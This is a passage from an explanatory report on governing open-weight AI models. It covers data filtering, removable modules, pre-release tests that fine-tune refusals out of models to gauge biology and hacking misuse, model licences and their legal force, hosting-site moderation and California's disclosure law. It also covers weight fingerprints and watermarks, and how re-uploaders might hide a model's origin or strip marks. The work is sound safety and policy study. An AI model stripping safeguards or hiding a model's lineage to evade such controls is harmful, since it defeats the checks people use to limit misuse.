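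These figures are far below the 305 million tokens in *Deep Ignorance*, but the two experiments are not directly comparable. Glarou and Jaggi measured how well a model predicts medical articles, while O'Brien and colleagues asked questions about facts. A model may pick up the style of medical articles well before it learns the facts in them.

### Removable modules and encrypted weights

Filtering deprives everyone of the removed knowledge, including vaccine researchers. It also depends on accurate labels, because a filter can only remove what somebody has recognised as dangerous. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) tested a method meant to tolerate labelling errors, using a model trained on Wikipedia. The method steers what the model learns about biology into a designated set of weights, which the developer then deletes. When some labels were wrong, it removed more of the biology knowledge than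 filtering did.

Roland and colleagues developed the idea into modules that a developer can include or leave out. Training on virology text always changes a small virology module, but changes the main weights only some of the time. In tests on models with 50 million to 5 billion weights, a model without the module performed much like one never trained on the virology text. With four modules, a single training run gives sixteen possible versions of a model.

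A lab could publish the version without the virology module and host the complete one for researchers it has vetted. The lab would have to delete the module from the published file, because anyone who had the module could switch it on. Anthropic, which took part in the research, calls the results preliminary and says it has not used the method in any production model.

Encryption could in theory let a developer publish weights and still control their use. Homomorphic encryption lets a computer calculate with encrypted data without decrypting it. The developer would publish an encrypted model but keep the ability to encrypt users' prompts, so nobody could use the model without the developer's cooperation. According to Casper and colleagues, existing systems are practical only for models with tens of millions of weights, hundreds of times smaller than the models in *Deep Ignorance*.

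Researchers have since used this kind of encryption with a larger model to hide the user's prompt from the company running the model, leaving the weights readable. *An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation* (2026) describes a system that put a 128-token prompt through a model with 8 billion weights in about six minutes on one data-centre processor. Even if encrypted weights became fast enough, users would still depend on the developer for every prompt and would lose much of what makes open weights useful.

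### Worst-case tests before release

Attackers can change a published model, so a developer learns little from testing only the version it plans to publish. When OpenAI tested gpt-oss for misuse, it therefore assumed an attacker who had technical skill and at least a million dollars' worth of computing but could not build such a model from scratch. After removing the model's refusals, OpenAI trained one version on biology problems, giving it a web browser to use, and another on 264 practice hacking challenges.

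The biology version improved substantially, partly because it no longer refused requests. It still scored below OpenAI's closed model o3 on all but one of the company's own biology tests, and OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below its threshold for high risk. In outside tests by the non-profit SecureBio, the retrained model did about as well as o3 and 3 to 5 points better than the open-weight DeepSeek R1. The hacking version barely improved. Without hints, it completed none of the attacks on simulated networks. Many of its failures had causes that had little to do with hacking, such as managing time badly or giving up too early.

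The test of Inkling was narrower than OpenAI's, because OpenAI also tried to teach its own model new dangerous skills. Thinking Machines ran its weapons and hacking tests on fine-tuned versions of Inkling that no longer refused requests, so the results show only what Inkling could already do. It reports that these versions offered no new help with weapons or hacking. Four outside organisations also examined Inkling before release, including FAR.AI for weapons and hacking.

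Neither test can establish that a model is safe to publish. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* cites the machine-learning professor David Krueger, who told Canadian members of parliament in February 2026 that existing tests can reveal danger but cannot demonstrate safety. The result depends on what kind of attacker the testers imagine. OpenAI acknowledges that its training sets were small and its supporting software simple, and that an attacker might gain more by adding back the documents that had been filtered out. The software that lets models plan and use tools will also keep improving. The weights of a model that stopped too early in 2025 will still be available in 2027, when better tools may improve its performance.

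These tests are still much better than counting refusals. Casper and colleagues knew of only one leading open-weight model, gpt-oss, whose developer had reported an adversarial fine-tuning test before release. Thinking Machines has since reported one for Inkling, although it says its models are not among the most capable.

### Whether reasoning can replace missing facts

Filtering training data works only if the model cannot deduce what the developer removed. Thinking Machines suspects that in biology it often can't, because much of the dangerous knowledge consists of specific experimental results, such as which reagents and conditions work. Scientists cannot deduce these from general principles and have to run the experiment or read about it. But the company concedes that a capable model might fill the gaps through general reasoning.

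There is some evidence that models fill gaps in their training data from related material. Rathi and Radford recall that GPT-2 picked up basic French from scraps of it in English documents. In the protein experiment, the unfiltered model became better at predicting the effects of virus mutations as it grew from 8 million to 3 billion weights. The filtered model, which had not trained on virus proteins, improved about 36% as much. That estimate is rough, with a range of 13% to 60%, but it suggests that knowledge of other proteins partly made up for the missing data.

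The objection is strongest for hacking. Someone who understands programming well can find a flaw by studying the code, and a developer could hardly filter out programming without ruining the model for ordinary work. Casper and colleagues list hacking among the areas where it is still unclear whether filtering can help, because attackers and defenders need much the same skills.

Roland and colleagues were asked whether their method would still be useful once models can work out missing knowledge. They replied that the developer of a closed model could watch for users who feed it large amounts of virology material, and that a model that has to work out the knowledge from documents needs more computation than one that already contains it. Only the second point applies to published weights, because nobody monitors how they are used. The extra computation would discourage some people, but probably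 not a well-funded group.

Filtering therefore looks worthwhile for biology, where it can make misuse harder, but much less promising for hacking. It worked better in larger models, but all the models tested were small and probably poor at reasoning, so this may not hold for stronger ones. A proper test would give two strong models, one of them trained on filtered data, the same scientific library and the same difficult task. Casper and colleagues knew of no such comparison in large models.

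## Licences on model weights and their copies

A developer that has no technical means to prevent misuse of its weights can still forbid it, usually through a licence. A licence is an owner's permission for others to use something, often on conditions. A magazine that prints a photograph without a licence, or breaks the licence's conditions, risks a lawsuit from the photographer. Developers license models in the same way, but these licences may not have the same legal force, because a developer may not own its weights in the way a photographer owns a picture.

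### Kinds of model licence

| Kind | Examples | What the user must do |
|---|---|---|
| Permissive | MIT, Apache 2.0 | Keep the copyright and licence notices |
| Use restrictions | OpenRAIL, Meta's Llama licences | Avoid a list of banned uses |
| Commercial threshold | GLM-5.3, MiniMax M3 | Get the developer's approval if the user's business is above a certain size |

Permissive licences come from open-source software. A company can modify an MIT-licensed model, sell it and keep its changes secret. Licences with use restrictions are newer. Many belong to a family called Responsible AI Licenses, or RAIL. The OpenRAIL versions let people share and adapt a model for any purpose that isn't on a list of banned uses, and the list also applies to models derived from the original. The small lab's ban on undisclosed AI-written political text is a restriction of this kind.

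*New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence to AI Model Behavioral Use* (McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues, 2025) describes a website that assembles RAIL licences from 10 compulsory restrictions and 15 optional ones. People used it to write more than 300 licences in 14 months. Restrictions on deceiving people were among the most popular, and restrictions on uses that risk death or injury were among the least popular.

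Some licences belong to more than one kind. Meta's Llama 2 licence combined a list of banned uses with a rule that companies with more than 700 million monthly users must ask for separate permission. *Latest open artifacts (#24)* (Brand and Lambert, 2026) reports that the licence for the Chinese model MiniMax M3 also has banned uses and a revenue threshold, and that companies selling access to Kimi K3 need a commercial agreement. It also reports that Western and Chinese developers moved in opposite directions in 2026, with Google and Meta switching to Apache 2.0 while the leading Chinese developers, many of whom had used MIT or Apache in 2025, became more restrictive.

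Permissive licences are still the most common. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face in January 2026. Of these, 85.0% stated a licence and 61.4% had a permissive one. Only 21.2% came with an acceptable use policy, a list of banned uses that may be part of the licence or a separate document.

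Licences are much rarer among the site's less popular models. McDuff and colleagues looked at 1.7 million models and found a licence on almost 650,000, or about 38%. Of those, 61.5% had open-source licences and 12.1% had licences with use restrictions.

### The security review in GLM-5.3's licence

Z.ai published GLM-5.2 under the MIT licence but wrote its own licence for GLM-5.3. According to noze, the new licence follows MIT almost word for word but adds one condition for companies that run a "Model as a Service" business. Such a business lets others run or fine-tune the model with meaningful control over the inputs, settings or training data. If the company and its affiliates together take in more than $10 billion over any 12 consecutive months, it must pass Z.ai's security review before using the model commercially.

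The condition does not apply to companies that build the model into specific product features, or that only relay requests to a model someone else hosts. It also does not apply to the smaller GLM-5.3-Flash, which Z.ai released under plain MIT terms.

The clause that Brand and Lambert quote lets Z.ai "reasonably" determine the scope and method of the review. They point out that the English text does not define "affiliates", although Chinese law defines the corresponding Chinese term. A small hosting company partly owned by a large one may therefore be unsure whether it needs a review.

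The revenue threshold is an odd safety measure, because a host's revenue does not show how carefully it screens its customers. A giant cloud company would need a review, while a start-up that keeps no logs and does not vet its customers would not. The clause would make more sense as a source of commercial leverage, since Z.ai sells hosted access to its models and competes with those cloud companies. Still, targeting very large hosts has a practical advantage, because they are easy to identify and have lawyers who read licences. They may well comply even if Z.ai could never win a case against them.

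### The legal argument against model licences

Whether a developer could win such a case is the subject of an article by two American law and computer science scholars, Henderson and Lemley (2024), in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*. Their argument about weights runs roughly as follows:

1. A copyright licence has force because using the work without permission would infringe the copyright.
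2. Copyright probably does not cover model weights, so there may be nothing to license.
3. Without copyright, the developer has to rely mainly on contract, which binds only people who agreed to it.
4. Copyright law may override even a valid contract if the contract tries to recreate the control over copying that copyright law withholds.
5. Many people who break a model licence therefore have little to fear from a lawsuit.

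The argument concerns American law. Henderson and Lemley cite scholars who raise similar doubts about copyright in weights under Canadian and European law, but contract rules differ by country.

### Whether copyright covers weights

The US Copyright Office registers only works with a human author. In 2023 it compared prompting a model to instructing a commissioned artist, because the person asks for something and the machine determines how to produce it. Henderson and Lemley think the same reasoning applies to training. Developers choose the data and the method, but an automatic process sets the billions of weights. American copyright also excludes procedures and methods of operation, and weights are arguably just a long procedure for turning inputs into outputs.

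Compiled software is a natural counterexample. Courts have protected object code since the early 1980s, although hardly anyone can read it. Henderson and Lemley answer that a compiler translates a program that a person wrote, whereas model weights are not a translation of anything a person wrote. This seems right for a typical model. A developer that hand-picked its training examples to produce a particular style might have a better claim, but it would still have to show that its choices determined what is in the weights.

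A developer could instead claim copyright in the weights as a compilation of its training data. But most of that data belongs to other people, the United States has no separate property right in databases, and collecting whatever a web crawler can reach involves little creative choice. The developer could also claim that the weights contain memorised copies of works it owns. Henderson and Lemley doubt that any company would want to argue this in court, since authors who sue AI companies make the same claim about their books and pictures.

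Copyright probably does protect the software that runs a model, but this helps the developer little because users can run the same weights with other programs.

Courts have since ruled on some related questions. In March 2025 a federal appeals court in Washington confirmed in *Thaler v. Perlmutter* that copyright requires a human author, which supports the second premise, although the case concerned a picture, not weights. In November 2025 a Munich court held that OpenAI's models contained copies of memorised song lyrics, while a London court held that the image model Stable Diffusion was not itself a copy of the pictures used to train it. Both European cases concerned other people's works, so neither decides whether a developer owns its weights. Chae and colleagues wrote in 2026 that there was still no settled precedent on the copyright status of weights.

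### People who never agreed

An agreement is easy to show when users had to click to accept it. Meta made people accept its terms before downloading Llama from the official page, and American courts usually enforce online terms if users had reasonable notice of them. Other people then share the same models without requiring anyone to accept the terms. Henderson and Lemley found a Stability AI image model that anyone could use through a web page with no terms on it.

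GLM-5.3 has no click-through step either. Hugging Face lists the download as ungated, and the licence is one of the files. To enforce its security review in an American court, Z.ai would probably have to argue that a cloud company accepted the licence by using the model while knowing about the terms. That argument is plausible for a large company with a legal department, but much less so for a hobbyist.

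A separate use policy has a weaker legal basis than a restriction in the licence. Chae and colleagues give the example of Alibaba, which released most of its Qwen models under Apache 2.0 and published a usage policy elsewhere, without mentioning it in the models' documentation. Apache 2.0 grants broad rights to use and share the work and leaves no obvious room for further bans, so a user could reasonably argue that Alibaba had already permitted the uses its policy prohibits. Qwen models made up 19.2% of Chae and colleagues' sample.

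Contract also binds fewer people than copyright. A copyright owner can sue a stranger who copies the work, even one who has not read the licence. A company with only a contract can generally sue only the other party to it. If that party is an individual with little money, the company may recover almost nothing, and it would have trouble proving how much the breach cost it.

### When copyright law overrides a contract

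In the United States, copyright is federal law and contract is mostly state law. Congress barred the states from creating rights equivalent to copyright, so judges have to decide whether a contract claim is equivalent to a copyright claim and therefore overridden by federal law, which lawyers call "pre-emption". They usually look for an extra element that makes the contract claim different in kind.

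Federal appeals courts disagree about what counts as an extra element. In *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996), Zeidenberg had bought a database of telephone listings and put it online, although the licence in the box allowed only non-commercial use. The court enforced the licence, reasoning that a contract affects only its parties and so is not equivalent to copyright. Several other courts follow this approach, under which copyright law almost never overrides a contract.

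The appeals court in New York took the opposite view in 2022. Genius, a website where fans transcribe song lyrics, accused Google of copying its transcriptions in breach of its terms. Genius did not own the lyrics, and the court held that Genius was using a contract to claim control over copying. A developer without copyright in its weights would be in a similar position, because pre-emption also covers material that copyright law deliberately leaves unprotected.

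In 2024, a California judge went further in a suit that the social network X brought against Bright Data for collecting public posts. The judge held that X's terms would set up a "private copyright system" and so obstruct the purposes of federal copyright law. Henderson and Lemley think this reasoning could defeat many model licences if other courts adopt it.

Their argument threatens some terms more than others. A ban on using a model to build a competitor is the most vulnerable, since it restricts copying and suppresses competition. A promise to pay usually survives, which may help developers such as Moonshot that require a commercial agreement. Henderson and Lemley concede that narrow bans on harmful uses also have a reasonable chance of surviving. A rule against impersonating real people, for instance, protects privacy and reputation, which copyright law does not cover. Even the California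 judge thought that state privacy laws should survive.

Other laws give developers little help. American hacking law punishes people who enter parts of a computer system that are off limits to them, but a developer that publishes weights has already given the public access to the whole file.

### Licences outside the courtroom

As of December 2024, Henderson and Lemley knew of no developer that had sued to enforce a ban on harmful uses, although suitable defendants were not hard to find. People had used Stable Diffusion to make sexual images of real people without their consent, which its licence appeared to forbid. San Francisco's city attorney, rather than a model developer, sued the owners of websites that offered such images. Henderson and Lemley suspect that AI companies avoid these lawsuits partly because they collect training data from other people's websites, sometimes against those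 sites' terms. If a company won a strict ruling on terms of use, courts might apply the same ruling to its own data collection.

A licence can influence people who will never face a lawsuit. Businesses avoid legal uncertainty, and research that Henderson and Lemley cite found that people feel bound by contracts even when a court would not enforce them. But the people influenced in this way are mostly those who meant no harm. Llama 3.2's licence, for example, forbids users to circumvent safety measures and makes no exception for researchers testing them. A criminal would ignore this clause, but a careful university might cancel its test because of it.

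Henderson and Lemley would rather have legislators ban harmful uses directly. A statute applies to everyone, including people who got the model from a third party, and elected officials have to answer for it. They admit that the First Amendment stops American governments from banning some harmful speech, such as much hate speech, that a private licence could forbid if courts enforced it.

### Suing the re-uploader or the publisher

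Suppose the lab in the example case made people click to accept a licence that requires them to include its text with any copy they share. The re-uploader accepted the licence but left it out of his copy. The lab has a contract with him, but the term he broke controls how people redistribute the weights, which is close to the control over copying that copyright gives. A court in New York might well hold that copyright law therefore overrides that term.

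The publisher broke the ban on undisclosed political text, which is easier to defend than a limit on who may copy the file because it concerns what readers are told. But he never agreed to the ban, so the lab's best legal argument is against someone with whom it has no contract.

If the weights were protected by copyright, the lab could sue the publisher for copying them without permission. But it might still be unable to enforce the disclosure rule itself, because American courts treat some licence terms as promises, and breaking a promise is a breach of contract, not copyright infringement.

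### Measuring how restrictions disappear

A licence can also fail much earlier, because later users never learn that it exists. Xu and colleagues traced the links between models in an October 2025 snapshot of Hugging Face, using the site's metadata and the models' descriptions, and found that visible restrictions halved every 1.31 steps. To identify ethical restrictions, a program searched the licence texts for signs such as "must not" close to a word like "surveillance". In a test on 200 licences that a person and a language model had also labelled, 96% of the licences the program flagged did contain restrictions, and it found 91% of the licences that had them.

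If every source model shows its restriction at the start, a half-life of 1.31 steps means that the share of descendants still showing one after *h* steps is

*S*(*h*) = (1/2)<sup>*h*/1.31</sup>.

This gives about 59% after one step, 35% after two and 20% after three. These percentages are calculated from the fitted curve rather than measured separately, but the curve fits the data closely (*R*² = 0.98). Llama, Mistral and Qwen models all showed large losses, at somewhat different rates.

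Xu and colleagues also measured how often the public record contains enough evidence to tell whether any restriction applies, using 1,916 source models with ethical restrictions and 133,812 descendants. This "auditable share" was 38% one step from the source, rose above half at some points between the second and fourth steps, and fell to 26% at the sixth and 9% at the seventh. The seventh step was therefore what they call the "governance horizon", the first step at which the share is 20% or less.

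The two measures can conflict for the same model. If someone fine-tunes a Llama model and labels the result as MIT-licensed, Meta's restrictions are no longer visible, but the model counts as auditable because the record is complete enough for a reader to work out what happened. The reverse happens when someone merges a Llama model with a model that has no licence and restates Meta's restrictions on the result. Those restrictions are visible, but the model does not count as auditable because nobody can tell what terms came with the other parent.

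The auditable share may be too low because Xu and colleagues treat a licence as unknown if it is neither a recognised permissive licence nor one with ethical restrictions. GLM-5.3's licence seems to be neither, so a model could apparently have a clear licence and still count as missing one.

The loss of visible restrictions may be worse than the curve shows, because the researchers could trace only derivatives whose public pages gave some clue to their parent models. If the re-uploader in the example did not name the lab's model, his copy would be missing from the data.

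Both measures describe what the public can see, not whether companies comply with the restrictions. A company may respect a restriction that its model page does not mention, or copy out the full list of banned uses and ignore it.

### Mergers and software packages

A restriction could easily be lost when models are merged, because the parent models may have conflicting terms. Xu and colleagues compared 2,289 merged models whose parents had mixed terms with 1,015 whose parents all had ethical restrictions. Developers gave permissive licences to 6.6% of the first group and 4.5% of the second. The difference remained after statistical adjustment, but the groups still differed in age. Both percentages are small, so merging explains only a little of the overall loss of restrictions.

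The researchers also looked at PyPI, the main public collection of Python software, to see whether the same thing happens there. They started from packages under the GPL, a copyleft licence, and scored the licences of packages that depended on them, directly or indirectly, from 0 (permissive) to 1 (strong copyleft). The average fell from 1.00 to 0.53 after one dependency step and 0.42 after two, then stayed between 0.30 and 0.42 for the next three.

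Xu and colleagues conclude that the collapse is specific to the way people derive open-weight models. The comparison with software supports this only in part, because the software index measures how strongly a licence requires openness, not whether a ban on harmful uses is visible or whether the record is complete. The first step also looks similar in the two settings, with a fall to 0.53 for software and to 59% on the fitted curve for models. The software average then levelled off, unlike the curve for models.

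A plausible reason for that difference is that a software package normally lists the other packages it needs to run, whereas a fine-tuned model already contains what it needs from its parent model and works just as well if nobody names the parent. A reader can follow a software package's list to the licence of each package on it.

### Why mandatory declarations did better

Hugging Face could fill in some of the missing licence terms itself. Xu and colleagues simulated what would happen if a site assigned terms to models whose licence was missing or unknown. Under an inheritance rule, such a model receives the strictest terms found among its ancestors. Under mandatory declaration, it also receives those terms where possible, and otherwise the site treats it as restricted by default. The table gives the average governance horizon, in steps, for different levels of enforcement.

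| Share of unknown models the site acts on | Inheritance | Mandatory declaration |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7 | 7 |
| 25% | 7.0 | 7.3 |
| 50% | 7.0 | 8.5 |
| 75% | 8.5 | 19.8 |
| 100% | More than 30 | More than 30 |

Inheritance cannot supply a licence when neither a model nor its ancestors have known terms. The model's licence stays unknown, and so does the status of every model later built from it, even one that also has a well-documented parent. Mandatory declaration solves this because every model the site acts on ends up with a known licence status.

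The advantage of mandatory declaration is less certain than the averages suggest. At 75% enforcement, the horizon ranged from 8 steps to more than 30, depending on which models the site happened to reach. The simulation also counts any declaration as a success. In practice, a default of "restricted" could attach bans that no developer chose, and hurried uploaders might pick any licence that let them finish the form.

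### Proposals for tracking compliance

Better labels would show people the terms, but not whether anyone follows them. McDuff and colleagues say tools for checking this are "severely lacking". Companies already scan software for components with problematic licences, but a scanner that finds a restricted model inside a product cannot detect whether the customer is using it to write phishing emails. McDuff and colleagues suggest a public forum for reporting violations, fingerprints that identify a model, and watermarks in its output.

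Xu and colleagues want records of a model's origin that don't depend on each new uploader. A hosting site could keep a register of which model came from which, or developers could attach digitally signed licence records or embed licence information in the weights. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that these mechanisms are at an early stage. Chae and colleagues propose standard documentation that names the models used to make a new one, including any whose outputs helped to train it. They also propose licences that are written for weights and incorporate the use policy.

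A register that relied on uploaders to name the parent model would miss the re-uploader in the example case, who does not want to advertise the lab's terms. A fingerprint might identify his copy, because fine-tuning often changes the weights only slightly. The site could compare his file with models it already held and display the lab's licence on his page. The publisher would then have seen the ban on undisclosed political text before downloading the model, and the lab would have a somewhat better case that the publisher had accepted it.

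The lab would still have to discover that its model wrote the story about the council election. The publisher runs his copy at home and puts only the article online, so the lab cannot check the weights for a fingerprint.

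## Model-hosting sites and cloud providers as points of control

Most people download published weights from one of a few large websites, and many rent the computers they run them on. The companies that operate these websites and rent out these computers can still refuse users after the weights are published. Tse and colleagues therefore expect identity checks and monitoring to move from developers to hosting sites and the businesses that run models for others.

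### Gates, content rules and removals

In *Moderating Model Marketplaces*, Gorwa and Veale (2023) studied how Hugging Face, the software site GitHub and the image-model site Civitai handled troublesome models. The sites generally preferred to make a model harder to get or use rather than remove it. On Hugging Face, an uploader can require people to accept a licence and share their contact details before they download a model. The site did not verify those details at the time, and Gorwa and Veale suggest that the step may be "friction theatre". Meta's Llama 2 had a stricter gate, which admitted only people whose email addresses were on an approved list.

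A site can also switch off the features that let visitors try a model in the browser or start it on a rented server with one click. It can show visitors which model a derivative was made from, but Hugging Face relies on the uploader to name that model.

In 2022 Hugging Face had to decide whether to keep hosting GPT-4chan, and it had no content policy for such a case. Yannic Kilcher, a machine-learning researcher and YouTuber, had trained the model on more than 130 million posts from a notoriously hateful section of the forum 4chan and used it to post there more than 30,000 times. Hugging Face's chief executive first offered to leave the model up if Kilcher added warnings and disabled the browser demo and one-click deployment. Staff eventually blocked access altogether, and one of them wrote that they could find no licence or gate that would limit the model to research.

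Hugging Face has since adopted much broader rules. The 2023 version restricts disinformation, malicious code and anything that violates an applicable licence. The licence rule could help developers, because a site can remove a model for breaking its licence whether or not a court would enforce that licence. In 2023 the site removed a model that apparently imitated the Chinese leader Xi Jinping singing. Staff cited an underlying software project's licence, which prohibits religious and political use. The published complaint is partly redacted, so it is unclear whether the project's owner, a government or somebody else filed it.

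The small lab in the example case could ask the site to apply the same rule to the re-uploader's copy, if the lab found it. But a site that enforces whatever licence an uploader chooses also has to interpret it. Gorwa and Veale point out that many countries would treat a satirical song about a head of state as legitimate political speech.

### Whether removed models come back

Removed models often reappear. In 2019 the creator of DeepNude, a program that turned photographs of clothed women into fake nudes, withdrew it after a public outcry. Other people reverse-engineered the model and put it on GitHub. GitHub took their versions down, but Gorwa and Veale still found several copies there in autumn 2023.

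GPT-4chan also remained available. The developers of text-generation-webui, a popular program for running language models, later told users that Hugging Face had shut the model down and gave them links to copies elsewhere.

Some Civitai users saved copies of models in case the site removed them. When Civitai tightened its rules on images of real people in 2023, one user described spending an hour downloading celebrity models. The site banned models of real people outright in May 2025. Two months later, Emanuel Maiberg of the news site 404 Media reported that users had re-uploaded about 5,000 of them to Hugging Face.

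Copies survived removal in these cases, but none of the cases includes user counts from before and after. The DeepNude copies on GitHub lacked the original's simple interface, so people needed more skill to use them. Removal may therefore have reduced misuse considerably, even though it never eliminated the model.

### California's rule for hosting sites

From 1 January 2027, a hosting site may not "knowingly make available" a generative AI system that does not place the disclosures California requires of developers, under the act reproduced in AGORA's *California AB 853 (California AI Transparency Act)* (2025). A hosting site is any website or app that lets Californians download a system's source code or weights, whether or not they pay.

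The disclosures are hidden marks in images, video and audio that identify which system made the content. Morgan Lewis' *New California AI Disclosure Rules Become Operative* (2026) notes that the act's requirements do not apply to generated text. A site could therefore presumably keep offering the re-uploader's newspaper model.

The rule originally applied to developers only if their systems had more than a million monthly users. Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026) reports that an amendment removed this threshold on 30 September 2026. Anyone who produces a publicly accessible image generator now has to mark its output, arguably including a hobbyist who fine-tunes one and uploads it.

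The word "knowingly" was a late addition. The draft described in the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *California AI Transparency Act* (2025) did not contain it, so a site hosting millions of models could have broken the law because of one unmarked model it did not know about. The final wording protects sites from this, but it also gives them a reason not to test the models they host, since the results could count against them. Developers also need not investigate how their licensees modify a system, so an unmarked derivative may be discovered only if an outsider tests it.

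The act does not define "knowingly". A site clearly knows that a model lacks a mark if its staff have tested the model and found none. It probably knows if the state's attorney general writes to it about that model, or if its staff have read a description in which the uploader says they removed the mark. It is much less clear whether knowing that many derivatives lack marks is enough.

Under European law, Gorwa and Veale explain, a hosting site becomes liable for illegal content only if it knows about the specific item and fails to act quickly. A complaint gives the site that knowledge if a diligent business could recognise the illegality from it without a detailed legal or factual examination. If California's courts read the state's rule similarly, it would mainly oblige sites to respond to such complaints.

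What counts as a system is also uncertain. In many image generators, separate software adds the mark after the model has made the picture, so the weights alone place no mark. If a strict reading treats the weights alone as the system, a site would already know that much of what it hosts places no mark. A court might avoid that result by treating the weights and the accompanying software as one system.

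The penalty is $5,000 per violation, and only public authorities can sue. Each day counts as a new violation for developers, large online platforms and camera makers, but the clause on daily penalties does not mention hosting sites. If each model were one violation, a site that ignored a single complaint could owe just $5,000, while a site with 10,000 unmarked models could owe $50 million.

### Inferring a model's ancestry

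A site could test an image model by generating a few pictures and running a detector on them. If this took one minute per model, ten processors could check 100,000 models in a week. The site could save much of this work if it knew which models were derived from which others, because it could start with derivatives of models known to lack a mark. The same knowledge would help it find re-uploads of models it had removed.

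Ancestry leaves traces in the weights because training normally starts from random numbers. Two models trained separately start from different numbers, and their corresponding weights remain largely unrelated. A fine-tuned model starts from its parent's weights and usually moves only a short way from them. For two models *A* and *B* of the same size and design, a simple measure of distance is

*d* = ‖*A* − *B*‖ / ‖*A*‖,

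where ‖*A*‖ is the square root of the sum of *A*'s squared weights. An exact copy has a distance of 0. Two unrelated models whose weights are similar in size and average about zero have a distance of about √2, or 1.41. A lightly fine-tuned copy is much closer to 0.

Researchers have developed more careful statistical tests of whether models are related. Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Independence Tests for Language Models*, compared all 210 possible pairs of 21 open-weight models and correctly identified every pair with a shared origin. However, the sample was small, and nobody had tried to disguise the models. Casper and colleagues report that other researchers have reconstructed models' family trees from weights alone.

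A re-uploader could try to hide a model's origin by reordering the units inside the network, together with the weights that connect them. The model would behave exactly as before but would appear unrelated to its parent by the simple distance. Zhu and colleagues designed a second test that resists this trick by matching the models' internal responses. Among the cases that remain difficult, Casper and colleagues list merged models, which have several parents, and distilled ones, which may share no weights or design with the original.

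They also consider continuous monitoring of a whole site beyond current methods, because mapping Hugging Face would take millions of comparisons and thousands of models may arrive each day. A site could probably manage narrower monitoring, such as comparing each new model with ten well-known models of the same design. At 5,000 new models a day, that would be 50,000 comparisons, each needing little computing. If the test wrongly reported a match once in 10,000 comparisons, staff would have about five false matches a day to investigate.

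### Marks in the weights

A developer can make its model easier to recognise by marking the weights before release. One method is to train the model to give a fixed, odd answer to a secret question. The developer can then ask a suspected copy that question, even if the copy runs on somebody else's server.

Another method adds a faint pattern to the weights. The developer uses a secret key to assign each weight a random sign, +1 or −1, and shifts the weight by a tiny amount *ε* in that direction. To check a copy, it multiplies every weight by its secret sign and adds up the results. In an unmarked model the positive and negative terms nearly cancel, whereas in a marked one every weight adds a little to the total. The strength of the signal, in standard deviations, is about

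*z* = *ε*√*n* / *σ*,

where *n* is the number of weights and *σ* is their typical size. With a billion weights, shifting each by a thousandth of *σ* gives a *z* of about 32, which chance could not plausibly produce.

This calculation applies to an unaltered copy. Casper and colleagues report that some marks have withstood serious attempts at removal, but that distillation or a combination of changes can defeat them. There is no standard test of how long different marks last. Tse and colleagues accept that people can defeat both marks and ancestry tests with some effort, but think they make anonymous misuse harder.

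If the small lab had marked its weights and shared the key with the hosting site, the site might have recognised the re-uploader's copy on the day it arrived.

### Whether GLM-5.3 needs a rented server

Tse and colleagues conclude that well-resourced groups pose most of the added misuse risk from the largest open models, because these models need expensive hardware. Others would have to rent a server, and the provider could check who they are. GLM-5.3, whose weights take up 756 gigabytes, is a useful test of this argument.

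For a model to answer quickly, its weights should fit in the fast memory of the processors that run it. Widely used data-centre processors have 80 or 141 gigabytes of this memory each. The table gives the smallest number of processors that can hold the weights, not counting the extra memory needed to process a user's text.

| Version of GLM-5.3 | Size | 80-gigabyte processors | 141-gigabyte processors |
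|---|---|---|---|
| As published | 756 GB | 10 | 6 |
| Half as many bits per weight | 378 GB | 5 | 3 |
| A quarter as many bits | 189 GB | 3 | 2 |

A typical server has eight processors. Eight of the smaller kind hold 640 gigabytes, too little for the published file, while eight of the larger kind hold 1,128 gigabytes, which is enough. A server with the larger kind would cost hundreds of thousands of dollars to buy, or $24 an hour to rent at an assumed price of $3 per processor per hour. A small criminal group that wanted the full model would therefore almost certainly rent.

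Compression makes renting computing power less necessary. In 2025 Apple sold a desktop computer with 512 gigabytes of memory for about $10,000, and the half-size version of the model would fit in that memory. The model would run more slowly and probably lose some accuracy, but no cloud provider would be involved. Early downloads of Unsloth's compressed copies suggest considerable demand for smaller versions. A criminal who wanted to attack thousands of targets at once would still need far more computing power than one desktop provides.

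How much a cloud provider can check depends on what it sells. A company that runs GLM-5.3 as a service has the usual powers of a host. A company that rents out an empty server sees the customer's account, payments and data traffic, but not normally which model is running. It could search customers' disks for known weights, but law-abiding businesses would object and a criminal could encrypt the file. It can therefore check who its customers are much more easily than what they do. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed making American cloud companies verify the identity of foreign customers. A customer turned away by one company can still try another, perhaps in a country with no such rule.

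### What the gates cost lawful users

Checks on cloud customers would mostly flag innocent people. Suppose 10,000 customers rent servers large enough to run GLM-5.3, and ten of them are planning an attack. A check that catches nine of the ten and wrongly flags 1% of the rest would flag about 109 customers, about 100 of them innocent.

Hosting sites also make mistakes. In October 2020 GitHub removed youtube-dl, a tool for downloading online videos, after the American recording industry complained. It restored the tool the following month, apparently on legal advice, and set up a $1 million fund to defend other developers. In 2021 it removed code that demonstrated an attack on email software made by Microsoft, which owns GitHub. Hacking groups were already using the flaws it targeted, but security researchers protested because they routinely publish such code once a fix is available. GitHub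 then adopted a narrower policy than it had first proposed.

Critics of strict hosting rules also argue that removals push people towards mirrors, which are copies on other sites that may have no rules. The re-uploads from Civitai give this some support, although those users went to Hugging Face, which has its own rules. Very large files are also expensive to mirror. A site that served 1,000 complete copies of GLM-5.3 would send 756 terabytes. File-sharing networks avoid much of that expense by having downloaders pass pieces of the file to one another.

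The value of stopping casual users depends on the type of harm. A single skilled hacker can damage many companies, so a control that stops 90 of 100 would-be hackers but misses the best ten may prevent little harm. With fake nude images, many offenders are ordinary people, including schoolchildren, and there may be one fewer victim each time one of them gives up. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *California AI Transparency Act* (2026) reports that "nudification" sites received more than 200 million visits in the first half of 2024. Those visitors chose ready-made services, and many would probably not bother to find model weights and run them themselves. Controls therefore seem well worth having for this kind of misuse, even though copies of the models remain in circulation.

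Controls at model-hosting sites and cloud providers would do much less about the article in the example case, since the publisher already runs his copy of the model at home. Taking down the re-uploader's page might still stop the next person from finding the model there.

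## Terms and disclosure duties for people who publish generated text

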